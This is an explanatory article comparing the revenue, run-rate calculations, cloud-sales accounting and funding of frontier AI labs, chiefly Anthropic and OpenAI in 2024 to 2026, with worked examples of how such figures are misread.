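# Comparing the revenue and scale of frontier AI labs, and what the figures say about competition and safety spending

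## How AI labs earn money and what is being compared

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or units of companies, that develop the most capable AI models. There are only a handful, mostly in the United States and China. They earn money by selling access to their models and spend it, along with large sums from investors, mainly on compute, the computing capacity needed to develop models and run them for users. The labs can be compared on several measures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the industry, tracks revenue, funding, valuations, staff, compute spending and product usage in the database behind *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025).

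The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (their recent sales extrapolated to a full year) has grown about fiftyfold in under three years. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at about $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. These totals are a little rough because the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently.

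### The companies

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that businesses and consumers each bring in about half of its revenue, and that it has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). That means roughly one user in twelve pays. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and sells mostly to developers and businesses. Its revenue for the same quarter was $17.0 billion.

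Anthropic's revenue figure is more authoritative than OpenAI's. Anthropic published its figure in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and it is legally answerable for the quarterly accounts there, although Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that they are unaudited. OpenAI has no listed shares. Dina (2026) recounted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that its results became public through unnamed people who knew what it had told investors, and through documents that the Wall Street Journal saw.

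Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are part of larger companies, which makes their earnings much harder to determine. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which Google builds into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, and runs on chips it designs. If a better Gemini leads people to search more, Google reports the extra money as search advertising revenue, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of it the lab earned. The same problem applies to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and earns most of its money from advertising.

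SpaceXAI, maker of the Grok models, is the former xAI, which the rocket company SpaceX acquired. Before that deal, xAI's run rate was under $1 billion, according to You and Bye. SpaceX now also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a contract in SpaceX's prospectus under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. A figure for SpaceX's "AI revenue" could therefore be mostly rent.

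The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which specialise in AI, and the internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance. Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and this limits what the developer can charge. For example, the American company Fireworks sells its own customers access to Moonshot's Kimi K3. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to the summary of an October 2026 study in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The study counts both direct sales and the money AI brings in indirectly through cloud services and advertising.

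### Ways of earning

Subscribers pay a fixed amount per period, however much they use the service within their plan's limits. Claude Pro, for example, costs $20 a month. Each additional question raises Anthropic's cost of serving a subscriber without raising its revenue from them. Subscriptions supplied 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's prospectus.

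The other 79% came from usage. Developers and firms pay by the token, a piece of text on average somewhat shorter than a word, and they pay more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Suppose a firm uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise 1,000 customer letters of 2,000 tokens each, and each summary is 200 tokens long. At $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, reading the letters costs $4 and writing the summaries costs $2, for a total of $6. The same job would cost $30 with the larger Fable 5.1.

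Usage revenue can grow without a single new customer, because an AI agent working through a long task calls the model repeatedly. It can also shrink quickly. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its sales in the previous three months. Falling prices reduce revenue per token but can also lead customers to use more tokens. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, gave the example of Vercel, a web-development company. In its July data, the average price per token fell 13.6%, the number of tokens rose 59%, and spending rose 37%. These figures cover one company in one month, so they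 do little more than illustrate the mechanism.

Labs also sell through cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing and software over the internet. A bank that already buys its computing from Amazon can add Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and pay for everything on one bill. Amazon keeps a cut and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic records the bank's full payment for Claude as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. OpenAI was late to start selling this way. Friar said its contract with Microsoft had held it back, and she expects sales through other clouds to be a strong source of growth in 2027.

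Advertising is the newest source of revenue and still a small one. For example, when a person asks ChatGPT for help planning a kitchen renovation, a labelled advertisement from a tile shop may appear, separate from the answer. In many campaigns the advertiser pays when someone clicks. Advertising reached a run rate of $1 billion in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company's total was over $40 billion at the time.

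### Revenue, cost, profit, cash and investment

News reports use these terms interchangeably, but for the AI labs the amounts they describe differ by tens of billions of dollars. The figures for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, which Nolan took from the company's filing, show how large the differences can be.

| Term | Meaning | Anthropic, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales that the company may record for the period | $17.0 billion |
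| Operating expenses | The costs of running the business: compute, staff, marketing and so on | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | Revenue minus operating expenses | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Net profit or loss | The result after everything else, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts | Loss of $23.3 billion |
| Liquidity | Cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of the period | $146.6 billion |

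Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss involved no payment to anyone. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to book that increase as a loss. Such changes in value made up $21.9 billion of the net loss.

Cash flow is a simpler measure because it counts only money that comes in and goes out. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion more cash than they used, while its accounts showed a net loss of $104 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noticed the same contrast in the half-year figures and called the company profitable. That is right about cash but too generous about profit, since Anthropic also had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, a figure that excludes the revaluation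 of the notes.

Many companies also publish an "adjusted" operating result, which leaves out costs the company chooses. Anthropic's excludes pay in shares and certain charitable donations, which turns its third-quarter loss into a profit of about $2.5 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion.

Investment is money that people put into a company in return for shares or a promise of repayment. It is not revenue, because it doesn't pay for the company's products. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public share offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, before fees. The total is about seven times its third-quarter revenue. A valuation is the price of the whole company that a share sale implies, not the amount raised. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of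 $1.25 trillion in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but had completed $11 billion of the round, which is about its adjusted loss for one quarter.

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity, so some of what they invest comes back to them as cloud sales. Ehsan (2026) observed in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* that this makes it hard to tell how much of the cloud demand would exist without their investment.

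Finally, a commitment is a promise to spend later, unlike a cost, which belongs to a period that has ended. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports $900.9 billion of commitments running to 2045, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. It would therefore be a mistake to compare the full amount with one year's revenue.

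### Two uses of compute

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, once told Fortune that "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because revenue appears in black in the accounts and a data centre appears in red. Fortune (2026) reprinted the remark when the company began its listing. The accounting point is sound, but a lab also needs data centres to make its next model, so whether a large compute bill is a bad sign depends on what the lab uses the computing power for.

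Labs use R&D compute for experiments and for training, the long process in which a model learns from data. Each lab decides how much to spend on it, and must pay whether or not anyone buys the result. Inference compute runs the finished model for users. The amount needed grows with every question they ask, and a lab must keep paying for it to have a product to sell.

Two hypothetical labs each earn $10 billion and spend $9 billion on compute. The first spends $3 billion of that on inference and $6 billion on R&D, so it makes $7 billion on its sales before other costs and is choosing to put most of that into future models. The second spends $8 billion on inference and $1 billion on R&D, so it makes only $2 billion on its sales before other costs and could cut very little without turning customers away.

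Real accounts seldom show clearly which kind of lab they describe. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its revenue was 1.72 times that amount, but Sacra cautions against reading the ratio as a margin on sales because the expense covers more than serving customers. Price lists do not help either, since they show what customers pay, not what an answer costs to produce. Some compute is also hard to classify. OpenAI's researchers run finished models to write code for their own experiments, which is technically inference but serves R&D. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that this usage, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

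Outsiders who estimate a lab's physical capacity, as opposed to its bill, usually express it in H100-equivalents, a unit based on one Nvidia chip.

### Three questions, three kinds of figure

People mostly use these numbers to judge which lab is ahead commercially, how much a lab could spend on safety, or which lab has the strongest models. Revenue alone can't answer all three questions, though readers may rely on it because it is the figure that makes headlines.

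Revenue is the right starting point for comparing commercial position, provided that it covers the same months and follows the same accounting rules for each company. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and in the third its revenue was $17.0 billion to OpenAI's $10 billion. Some of that gap comes from differences in how the two companies record cloud sales. Their third-quarter growth rates were close, at about 47% for Anthropic and nearly 50% for OpenAI. Profit would be a poor substitute for revenue because a company can deliberately give up profit to win customers, and OpenAI had been cutting its prices aggressively.

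How much a lab could spend on safety work (research, testing and safeguards meant to stop AI models from causing serious harm) depends on the money left after unavoidable costs and on the money it already holds or can raise. Revenue alone may overstate or understate this amount. Anthropic made an operating loss on its $17.0 billion of revenue, yet it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. OpenAI's adjusted costs were more than double its revenue, so investors were in effect paying for over half of its work, including safety. For Google DeepMind, the relevant funds are Alphabet's. Knowing how much a lab could afford would still not show how much it spends on safety.

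Measuring the strength of models requires testing them, though R&D compute may hint at how strong future models will be. Revenue is an imperfect measure because customers also buy on price, out of habit, or because a product is already on their cloud provider's bill. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models were weaker relative to their rivals for a time around the third quarter, yet its revenue still rose by almost half. It had risen 144% the quarter before, however, so model quality may well have made a difference. The Chinese labs are a starker example of revenue differing from model strength. You and Bye put the run rate of each specialised Chinese developer below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, against a reported $65 billion for Anthropic in July. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached only six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber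 capabilities.

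## Reading a run-rate figure

A run rate is useful for a business whose sales can double within months, but people often mistake it for a year's income. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, while EconoTimes reported that its recognised revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. The two figures are compatible. They differ mostly because the run rate projects recent sales over a full year, while the revenue figure covers only nine months, including earlier months when sales were lower.

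### How the labs calculate it

Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, multiplying its monthly subscription fees by 12, and adding the results. The software developer Willison (2026) repeated this formula in May from a Reuters column that cited an unnamed source. According to Ehsan, Anthropic has since given the same formula in its prospectus.

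A hypothetical lab that earned $500 million from usage in the last 28 days and earns $100 million a month from subscriptions has a run rate of $7.7 billion, which is 13 times the usage revenue ($6.5 billion) plus 12 times the subscription revenue ($1.2 billion). If subscriptions still supply about a fifth of Anthropic's sales, its $81 billion run rate corresponds to roughly $4.9 billion of usage revenue in four weeks and $1.4 billion of subscription revenue a month.

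Multiplying revenue from a 28-day period by 13 gives a figure for 364 days. Each period contains exactly four weekends, when office workers presumably use Claude less. A cruder method is to multiply one month's revenue by 12. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes this method as common. With constant daily sales, it gives a figure about 10% lower in February than in July because February is shorter.

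OpenAI's formula for its run rate does not seem to be public. It may be one month's revenue times 12, but companies calculate run rates differently. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some annualise recent bookings (newly signed contracts) instead of revenue. Outsiders can at best compare OpenAI's run rates with its quarterly revenue once that is published.

Journalists also use "annual recurring revenue", or ARR, as if it meant the same thing. Epoch AI distinguishes the two in the notes to its company database. Annualised revenue extrapolates all recent revenue, while annual recurring revenue excludes one-off sales. Epoch AI expects the two to be close for most AI companies, but the gap depends on how strictly one defines "recurring". Suppose $50 million of the invented lab's usage came from a customer's one-off job converting its old software. Excluding that job lowers the lab's figure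 from $7.7 billion to about $7.1 billion. If only subscriptions count as recurring, the figure falls to $1.2 billion.

A single customer can noticeably change the run rate, even at Anthropic's size. Willison (2026) repeated an anonymous story from Axios about a company that spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for its staff. If all that spending fell within one 28-day window, it would have added $6.5 billion to the run rate. Anthropic also cautions that its run rate can include sales to customers it later finds to be breaking its rules.

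### Why a run rate exceeds past revenue

When sales are growing, a run-rate figure is higher than the past year's revenue because sales were lower for most of that year. The faster the growth, the larger the gap.

Let R be the current run rate and suppose that sales multiply by g each year at a steady pace. Then t years ago the run rate was R/gᵗ. Adding up sales over the past year means integrating R/gᵗ from t = 0 to t = 1, which gives R × (1 − 1/g) / ln(g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing R by this total gives:

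run rate ÷ past year's revenue = ln(g) / (1 − 1/g)

If growth continues, the same reasoning gives the coming year's revenue as (g − 1) / ln(g) times the run rate.

| Yearly growth in sales | Run rate ÷ past year's revenue | Next year's revenue ÷ run rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2-fold | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| 3-fold | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| 10-fold | 2.56 | 3.91 |

A lab growing tenfold a year will have a run rate two and a half times its revenue over the last twelve months, even if it exaggerates nothing. If sales are shrinking, the run rate understates the past year's revenue.

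Real growth is uneven, which can change the ratio of year-end run rate to annual revenue a good deal. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Steady growth would have given a ratio of about 2.5. The company's revenue for the year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to its prospectus (reported by Reuters and cited in Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), so the actual ratio was about 2.0. Growth was probably faster in the first half of the year, which left more months close to the final level. As a forecast for 2026, $9 billion would have been far too low, since Anthropic took in more than that in the second quarter alone.

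### The two companies' run rates since 2024

The table below lists the main figures in billions of dollars. Most of Anthropic's figures up to May 2026 come from company announcements that Willison gathered; the two oldest come from InterCapital, an investment firm. Ehsan calculated Anthropic's $71 billion figure for September. OpenAI's figures come from press reports and from You and Bye. Those for early 2024 and April 2026 are approximate because they were calculated by subtracting Anthropic's figures from the two companies' combined totals.

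| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.09 | about 2 |
| End of 2024 | 1 | 5.5 to 6 |
| August 2025 | – | 13 |
| End of 2025 | 9 | 20 |
| 12 February 2026 | 14 | – |
| Early April 2026 | 30 | about 25 |
| May 2026 | 47 | – |
| End of July 2026 | over 65 | – |
| Mid-August 2026 | – | over 40 |
| End of September 2026 | about 71 | almost 50 |
| End of October 2026 | about 81 | – |
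| End of November 2026 | – | about 50 |

Anthropic grew about elevenfold in 2024, ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, then grew about 2.5-fold in the first eleven months of 2026.

Growth rates need the same care as levels. InterCapital reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic's business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026, but the run rate rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion, a little more than tripling. Tripling every quarter for a year would be 81-fold growth, so Amodei was almost certainly describing an annualized rate.

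### Checking Anthropic's run rates against its accounts

Readers had reason to be wary of these numbers before Anthropic published its accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* noted that the July figure came from one unnamed person ahead of a share sale, and that second-quarter revenue annualised to only about $46 billion. Willison was less worried about Anthropic's own announcements, because most of them accompanied fundraising and lying to investors would be securities fraud.

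The run rates in the table can now be checked against the accounts. If we assume that sales grew steadily between each pair of run rates, and date the May figure to the 15th, we can add up the sales in each quarter to get its implied revenue. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gives the first quarter's recognised revenue as $4.73 billion, and the prospectus gives the later quarters'.

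| 2026 | Revenue implied by run rates | Recognised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $3.9 billion | $4.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.1 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September | $16.5 billion | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic earned more in every quarter than its run rates implied, so there is no sign that it inflated them. Third-quarter revenue also supports the July figure. It annualises to $67.8 billion, which would be hard to explain if July's run rate had been much below $65 billion.

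The first-quarter shortfall probably comes from the formula. A 28-day total reflects sales in the middle of the window, two weeks before the figure's date. Anthropic's sales grew by about 1.4% a day between February and April, so a figure two weeks out of date was 18% too low. The gap shrank later in the year as growth slowed. Announcements such as "surpassed $30 billion" also give only a minimum, which lowers the implied revenue slightly more.

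Anthropic's run-rate figure lags actual sales during sustained growth, though one unusually strong month would inflate it. The common complaint that run rates overstate revenue by using a company's best month is therefore only partly right for Anthropic.

The $81 billion run rate for October has not yet been checked in the same way. If sales held at October's level through December, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion.

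### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

According to Fortune, Amodei thought in December 2025 that Anthropic's revenue might well pass OpenAI's within a year. It did, though the date depends on which measure of revenue one uses.

In mid-February, Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion and OpenAI's was above $20 billion. By early April, Anthropic's was $30 billion and OpenAI's was about $25 billion. If both grew steadily between those dates, Anthropic would have passed OpenAI in March.

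OpenAI still had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter. Its run rates suggest about $5.6 billion, compared with Anthropic's $4.7 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic led by $11.5 billion to $6.7 billion, according to KSL. So for some weeks in the spring, Anthropic was larger by run rate, while OpenAI had more revenue in the latest completed quarter.

Rankings by revenue over the previous twelve months take even longer to change. Anthropic's revenue for the year to June 2026 was about $19.7 billion, with $16.3 billion in the latest half-year and roughly $3.4 billion in the half-year before. The $3.4 billion follows from the first-half 2025 figure of $1.16 billion in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's run rates imply about $20 billion for the same twelve months, so the two companies were roughly level at midsummer, three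 months after their run rates had crossed.

All these dates use each company's own accounting for cloud sales, and a common method would move them later.

### OpenAI's $70 billion

In mid-August 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion. On 29 September, Mills reported that it was nearing $70 billion. Together, the two reports suggested growth of about 70% in six weeks. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its September run rate was approaching $50 billion.

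The figures used different definitions. Dina (2026) reconstructed their origins in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The August figure still included payments OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to cloud customers, although those payments had stopped around April. The $70 billion figure came from investors trying to make OpenAI's revenue comparable to that of Anthropic, which counts cloud sales more generously. OpenAI itself gave investors the figure of almost $50 billion.

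Accounts differ on whether the higher figure came from OpenAI. Reuters reported that the company had indicated it to investors at a separate event, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor, who estimated it after Friar said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

Friar's percentage lets us check both totals. If the run rate grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $29 billion, and steady growth would give about $9.7 billion in revenue for the quarter. If it grew 70% to reach $70 billion, it started at about $41 billion, and the quarter's revenue should have been about $13.6 billion. OpenAI reported $10 billion, which fits a run rate of $50 billion, not $70 billion.

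The starting level of $41 billion is also very close to August's "over $40 billion". The investor may have assumed that the August figure described the start of the quarter and added 70%, which gives $68 billion. This is a guess, and it doesn't fit well with the explanation that the investor was adjusting for Anthropic's accounting, though both could have played a part.

A day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Someone who saw only the headlines could believe that OpenAI had hit $70 billion in September, or that it would in December. At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so it would have to grow by 40% in December to meet the forecast.

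### Outside trackers and trend lines

Some firms, such as TickerTrends, sell or publish their own estimates of private companies' revenue. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic ARR达741亿美元，大幅领先OpenAI，但增速开始放缓* reported TickerTrends' 2026 estimates, which put Anthropic's run rate at $69.6 billion in June and $74.1 billion in July. These estimates were too high, although TickerTrends was right that Anthropic's growth was slowing. Judging by the figures on either side, Anthropic's run rate was probably about $57 billion at the end of June, and Ehsan puts it at only $71 billion three months later. A run rate of $74.1 billion from July onwards would also have produced $18.5 billion of revenue in the third quarter, $1.5 billion more than Anthropic recorded.

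The same report concluded that OpenAI was growing faster because it was up 65.2% since its last published figure, while Anthropic was up 57.7%. Those percentages imply earlier figures of $25 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI was at $25 billion around the end of March and Anthropic reached $47 billion in May, so the report compared about four months of OpenAI's growth with two or three months of Anthropic's.

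Extending a trend line makes the assumptions easier to see. In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each company's run rates, starting when the company first passed $1 billion. The fitted rates were 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold a year for Anthropic. The extended lines cross in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval for the date of February 2026 to April 2027.

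The crossing probably happened in March, at about $25 billion, which was inside that interval but near its early edge. Epoch AI had also seen signs that Anthropic's growth slowed after July 2025, to sevenfold a year. A version of the model with that slowdown fitted the past data better, by a likelihood ratio of about seven to one, but its forecast was less accurate because it moved the crossing to December 2026. Anthropic's growth instead accelerated sharply in early 2026, which You and Bye connect with the arrival of much more capable coding agents. No one could have predicted that from the earlier revenue figures.

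Trend lines extended from the end of 2025 were too low for Anthropic and too high for OpenAI. Tenfold annual growth would have taken Anthropic to about $61 billion by the end of October, but it reached $81 billion. Annual growth of 3.4-fold would have taken OpenAI to about $61 billion by the end of November, but it reached $50 billion. The companies' own plans, as relayed by Epoch AI, were less accurate than the trend line for Anthropic and more accurate for OpenAI. Anthropic had projected growth of fourfold or less for 2026 and had exceeded that by May. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth and had reached 2.5-fold by November.

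Epoch AI stated that its interval covered only the statistical noise in the data and was not an overall forecast. It also warned that such high growth rates often slow. Both cautions were reasonable. The width of the interval was the most useful part of the work, and readers who remembered only "August 2026" missed it.

### The third-quarter slowdown

Anthropic's sales growth slowed more sharply within the third quarter than the fall in its quarterly growth rate, from 144% to 47%, suggests. From the end of July to the end of September, the run rate rose from just over $65 billion to about $71 billion, or roughly 4% a month. Much of the 47% came from growth in May and June, which raised revenue for all of the third quarter but only part of the second.

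The formula from earlier in this section also works for a quarter if g is the quarterly growth rate. If Anthropic had grown steadily at 47% a quarter, its run rate at the end of September would have been about 1.2 times its annualised revenue for the quarter, or $82 billion. Allowing for the two-week lag lowers that to about $77 billion, still well above $71 billion.

The run rate rose by about 14% in October. Growth at that rate for a year would multiply sales almost fivefold, while growth at the August and September pace would multiply them by about 1.7. One month of growth is weak evidence for either projection.

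Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, held a briefing to reassure worried investors, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. In explaining the slower growth, Mowshowitz gave more weight to the weakness of Anthropic's models at the time than to claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Price cuts and discounts may also have slowed growth. Adding back the $600 million of them that Nolan reported would raise third-quarter growth to about 52%, though this ignores any extra usage that the lower prices encouraged.

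The case for a summer lull is fairly weak. OpenAI's revenue growth picked up in the same three months. OpenAI sells more to consumers than Anthropic does, so its seasons may differ, but its business sales were reportedly growing faster than the rest. Anthropic's 2025 figures don't show a clear summer dip either. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew roughly 70% in the third and about 50% in the fourth. If summer had slowed sales, growth should have recovered in the autumn.

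Holidays could still distort a particular run rate. If business customers cut their usage by 40% over the last ten days of December, a 28-day window ending on 31 December would contain about 14% less usage than normal, and multiplying by 13 would extend that drop to the whole year. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that holidays can move the figure, and it expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply. A weak number in early January could therefore reflect either the holidays or a slowdown, and it could be hard to tell which until February's number arrives.

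## Putting Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue on the same basis

Part of the gap between Anthropic's revenue run rate of $81 billion and OpenAI's of about $50 billion comes from accounting. Anthropic records the full value of sales through cloud providers, while OpenAI records only its share. The difference is large because Anthropic makes 44% of its revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the amended prospectus analysed in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026).

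### One $100 sale, recorded three ways

Suppose a bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, and running the model costs Anthropic $40. Anthropic and Amazon split the remaining $60 of gross margin equally, so each gets $30. The even split matches a report, cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), that Anthropic gives cloud providers around half of its gross margin on such sales. The $40 running cost is invented. Epoch AI considered gross margins from 40% to 80%, which would put Amazon's cut between $20 and $40.

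Under gross reporting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's $30 as an expense. Under net reporting, it would record $70 and no such expense. By contrast, under OpenAI's former arrangement with Microsoft, Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers, paid for the compute, and passed 20% of the sales on to OpenAI.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting | OpenAI's former Microsoft terms |
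|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue recorded | $100 | $70 | $20 |
| Cloud's cut, as an expense | $30 | – | – |
| Compute cost | $40 | $40 | – |
| Left for the lab | $30 | $30 | $20 |

Switching from gross to net reporting lowers Anthropic's revenue by 30% in this example but doesn't change its profit. The profit margin rises from 30% to 43% because the same $30 is now a share of $70. Applying the published margin to the adjusted revenue will therefore give the wrong profit.

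The $20 in the last column is small mainly because OpenAI had no compute to pay for. After subtracting compute and Amazon's cut, Anthropic has $30 left of its $100, so the gap between it and OpenAI's $20 is much smaller than the gap in revenue.

### Principal and agent

Under US accounting rules, a company must report revenue gross if it is the principal in a sale, meaning it controls the product or service before the customer gets it. It must report revenue net if it is an agent, meaning it arranges for someone else to provide the product or service. For example, a hotel that fills a $100 room through a booking site controls the room, so it records $100 in revenue and treats the site's commission as a cost. The site records only its commission.

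Control is harder to judge when one company's model runs on another company's machines, so accountants look for signs of it, such as who must put things right if the service fails, who loses money if capacity bought in advance goes unsold, and who sets the price. These signs can conflict. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed for Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, described the test as who controls the client relationship and is ultimately responsible for delivering the product.

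Anthropic sees itself as the principal, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the arguments they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

The companies' cloud arrangements also differ. Anthropic pays for the compute behind its cloud sales and bears the cost if that compute sits idle, which supports treating it as the principal. The customer's single bill from Amazon is evidence against this. In OpenAI's case, Microsoft bore the cost of compute, so there was a stronger argument that Microsoft was the principal and OpenAI was closer to a supplier collecting a royalty. Both accounting treatments can therefore be lawful, and the difference need not mean that Anthropic's accounting is aggressive or OpenAI's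 is conservative.

### OpenAI's terms with Microsoft

OpenAI's 20% share fell to nothing when the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If a bank spends $100 on Claude through Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic's revenue rises by $100, but if it spends the same amount on an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts, OpenAI's revenue doesn't rise. A year earlier, it would have risen by $20. The change also makes OpenAI's growth across April look slightly slower than it was, because OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from these sales even if customers kept buying.

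The size of the sales is unclear. Epoch AI suggests, as a high estimate, that Microsoft's compute for running OpenAI's models could be about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet, so the sales could be substantial.

### The $8 billion accusation

In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, argued in an internal memo that Anthropic's accounting for its revenue-sharing arrangements with Amazon and Google overstated its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. She added that OpenAI's figures were closer to what a public company would have to report. The Verge obtained the memo, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

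The accusation mattered at the time because the companies' run rates were close. OpenAI's was about $25 billion, so a reduced figure of $22 billion would have made Anthropic the smaller company. But if both run rates grew steadily between the known figures, Anthropic would have passed OpenAI about two weeks later, even with its figure reduced.

Two other estimates of the adjustment are much lower than Dresser's $8 billion, which was 27% of the $30 billion run rate. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios in September that net reporting would reduce the company's revenue by about 6% to 10%. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025, or 8% of its revenue.

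These estimates conflict only if all of them measure the cloud providers' cut. Some arithmetic suggests that Dresser was measuring something else. If 44% of the $30 billion came through clouds, cloud sales were running at $13.2 billion a year:

- Subtracting a cut of 20% to 40% of those sales removes $2.6 billion to $5.3 billion.
- Applying OpenAI's former Microsoft terms, under which the lab records only 20%, removes $10.6 billion.

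Dresser's $8 billion falls between these results. The clouds' cut alone would account for it only if they kept 61 cents of every dollar of cloud sales, far above the range Epoch AI considered. Applying OpenAI's Microsoft terms would produce it if cloud sales were $10 billion, a third of Anthropic's run rate. That share is quite plausible for April, since it lies between the 20% to 25% or so that Epoch AI inferred for 2025 and the 44% in the later prospectus.

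Dresser most likely recorded Anthropic's sales the way OpenAI recorded its own, though this is a guess about her method. If so, the $8 billion is a reasonable estimate of how much less revenue Anthropic would report under OpenAI's contract. It is a poor measure of how much Anthropic overstated its revenue, because Anthropic had a different contract and paid for its own compute.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts provide another check on the clouds' cut of revenue. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, including $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure, $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations and about $1.0 billion of pay in shares. That leaves $4.6 billion for everything else. A 27% cut would have taken $4.5 billion of this, leaving $0.1 billion for all cash salaries, advertising and offices, so the cut must be well below 27%, at least now. This assumes that Anthropic books the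 cut outside its compute expense, as the research firm Futurum Group reported in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

The two lower estimates also have a problem. If cloud providers handle 44% of Anthropic's sales and keep 20% to 40% of each sale, their share is 9% to 18% of Anthropic's revenue. That barely overlaps with the Axios source's range of 6% to 10%, which would mean the providers keep only 14% to 23% of each sale.

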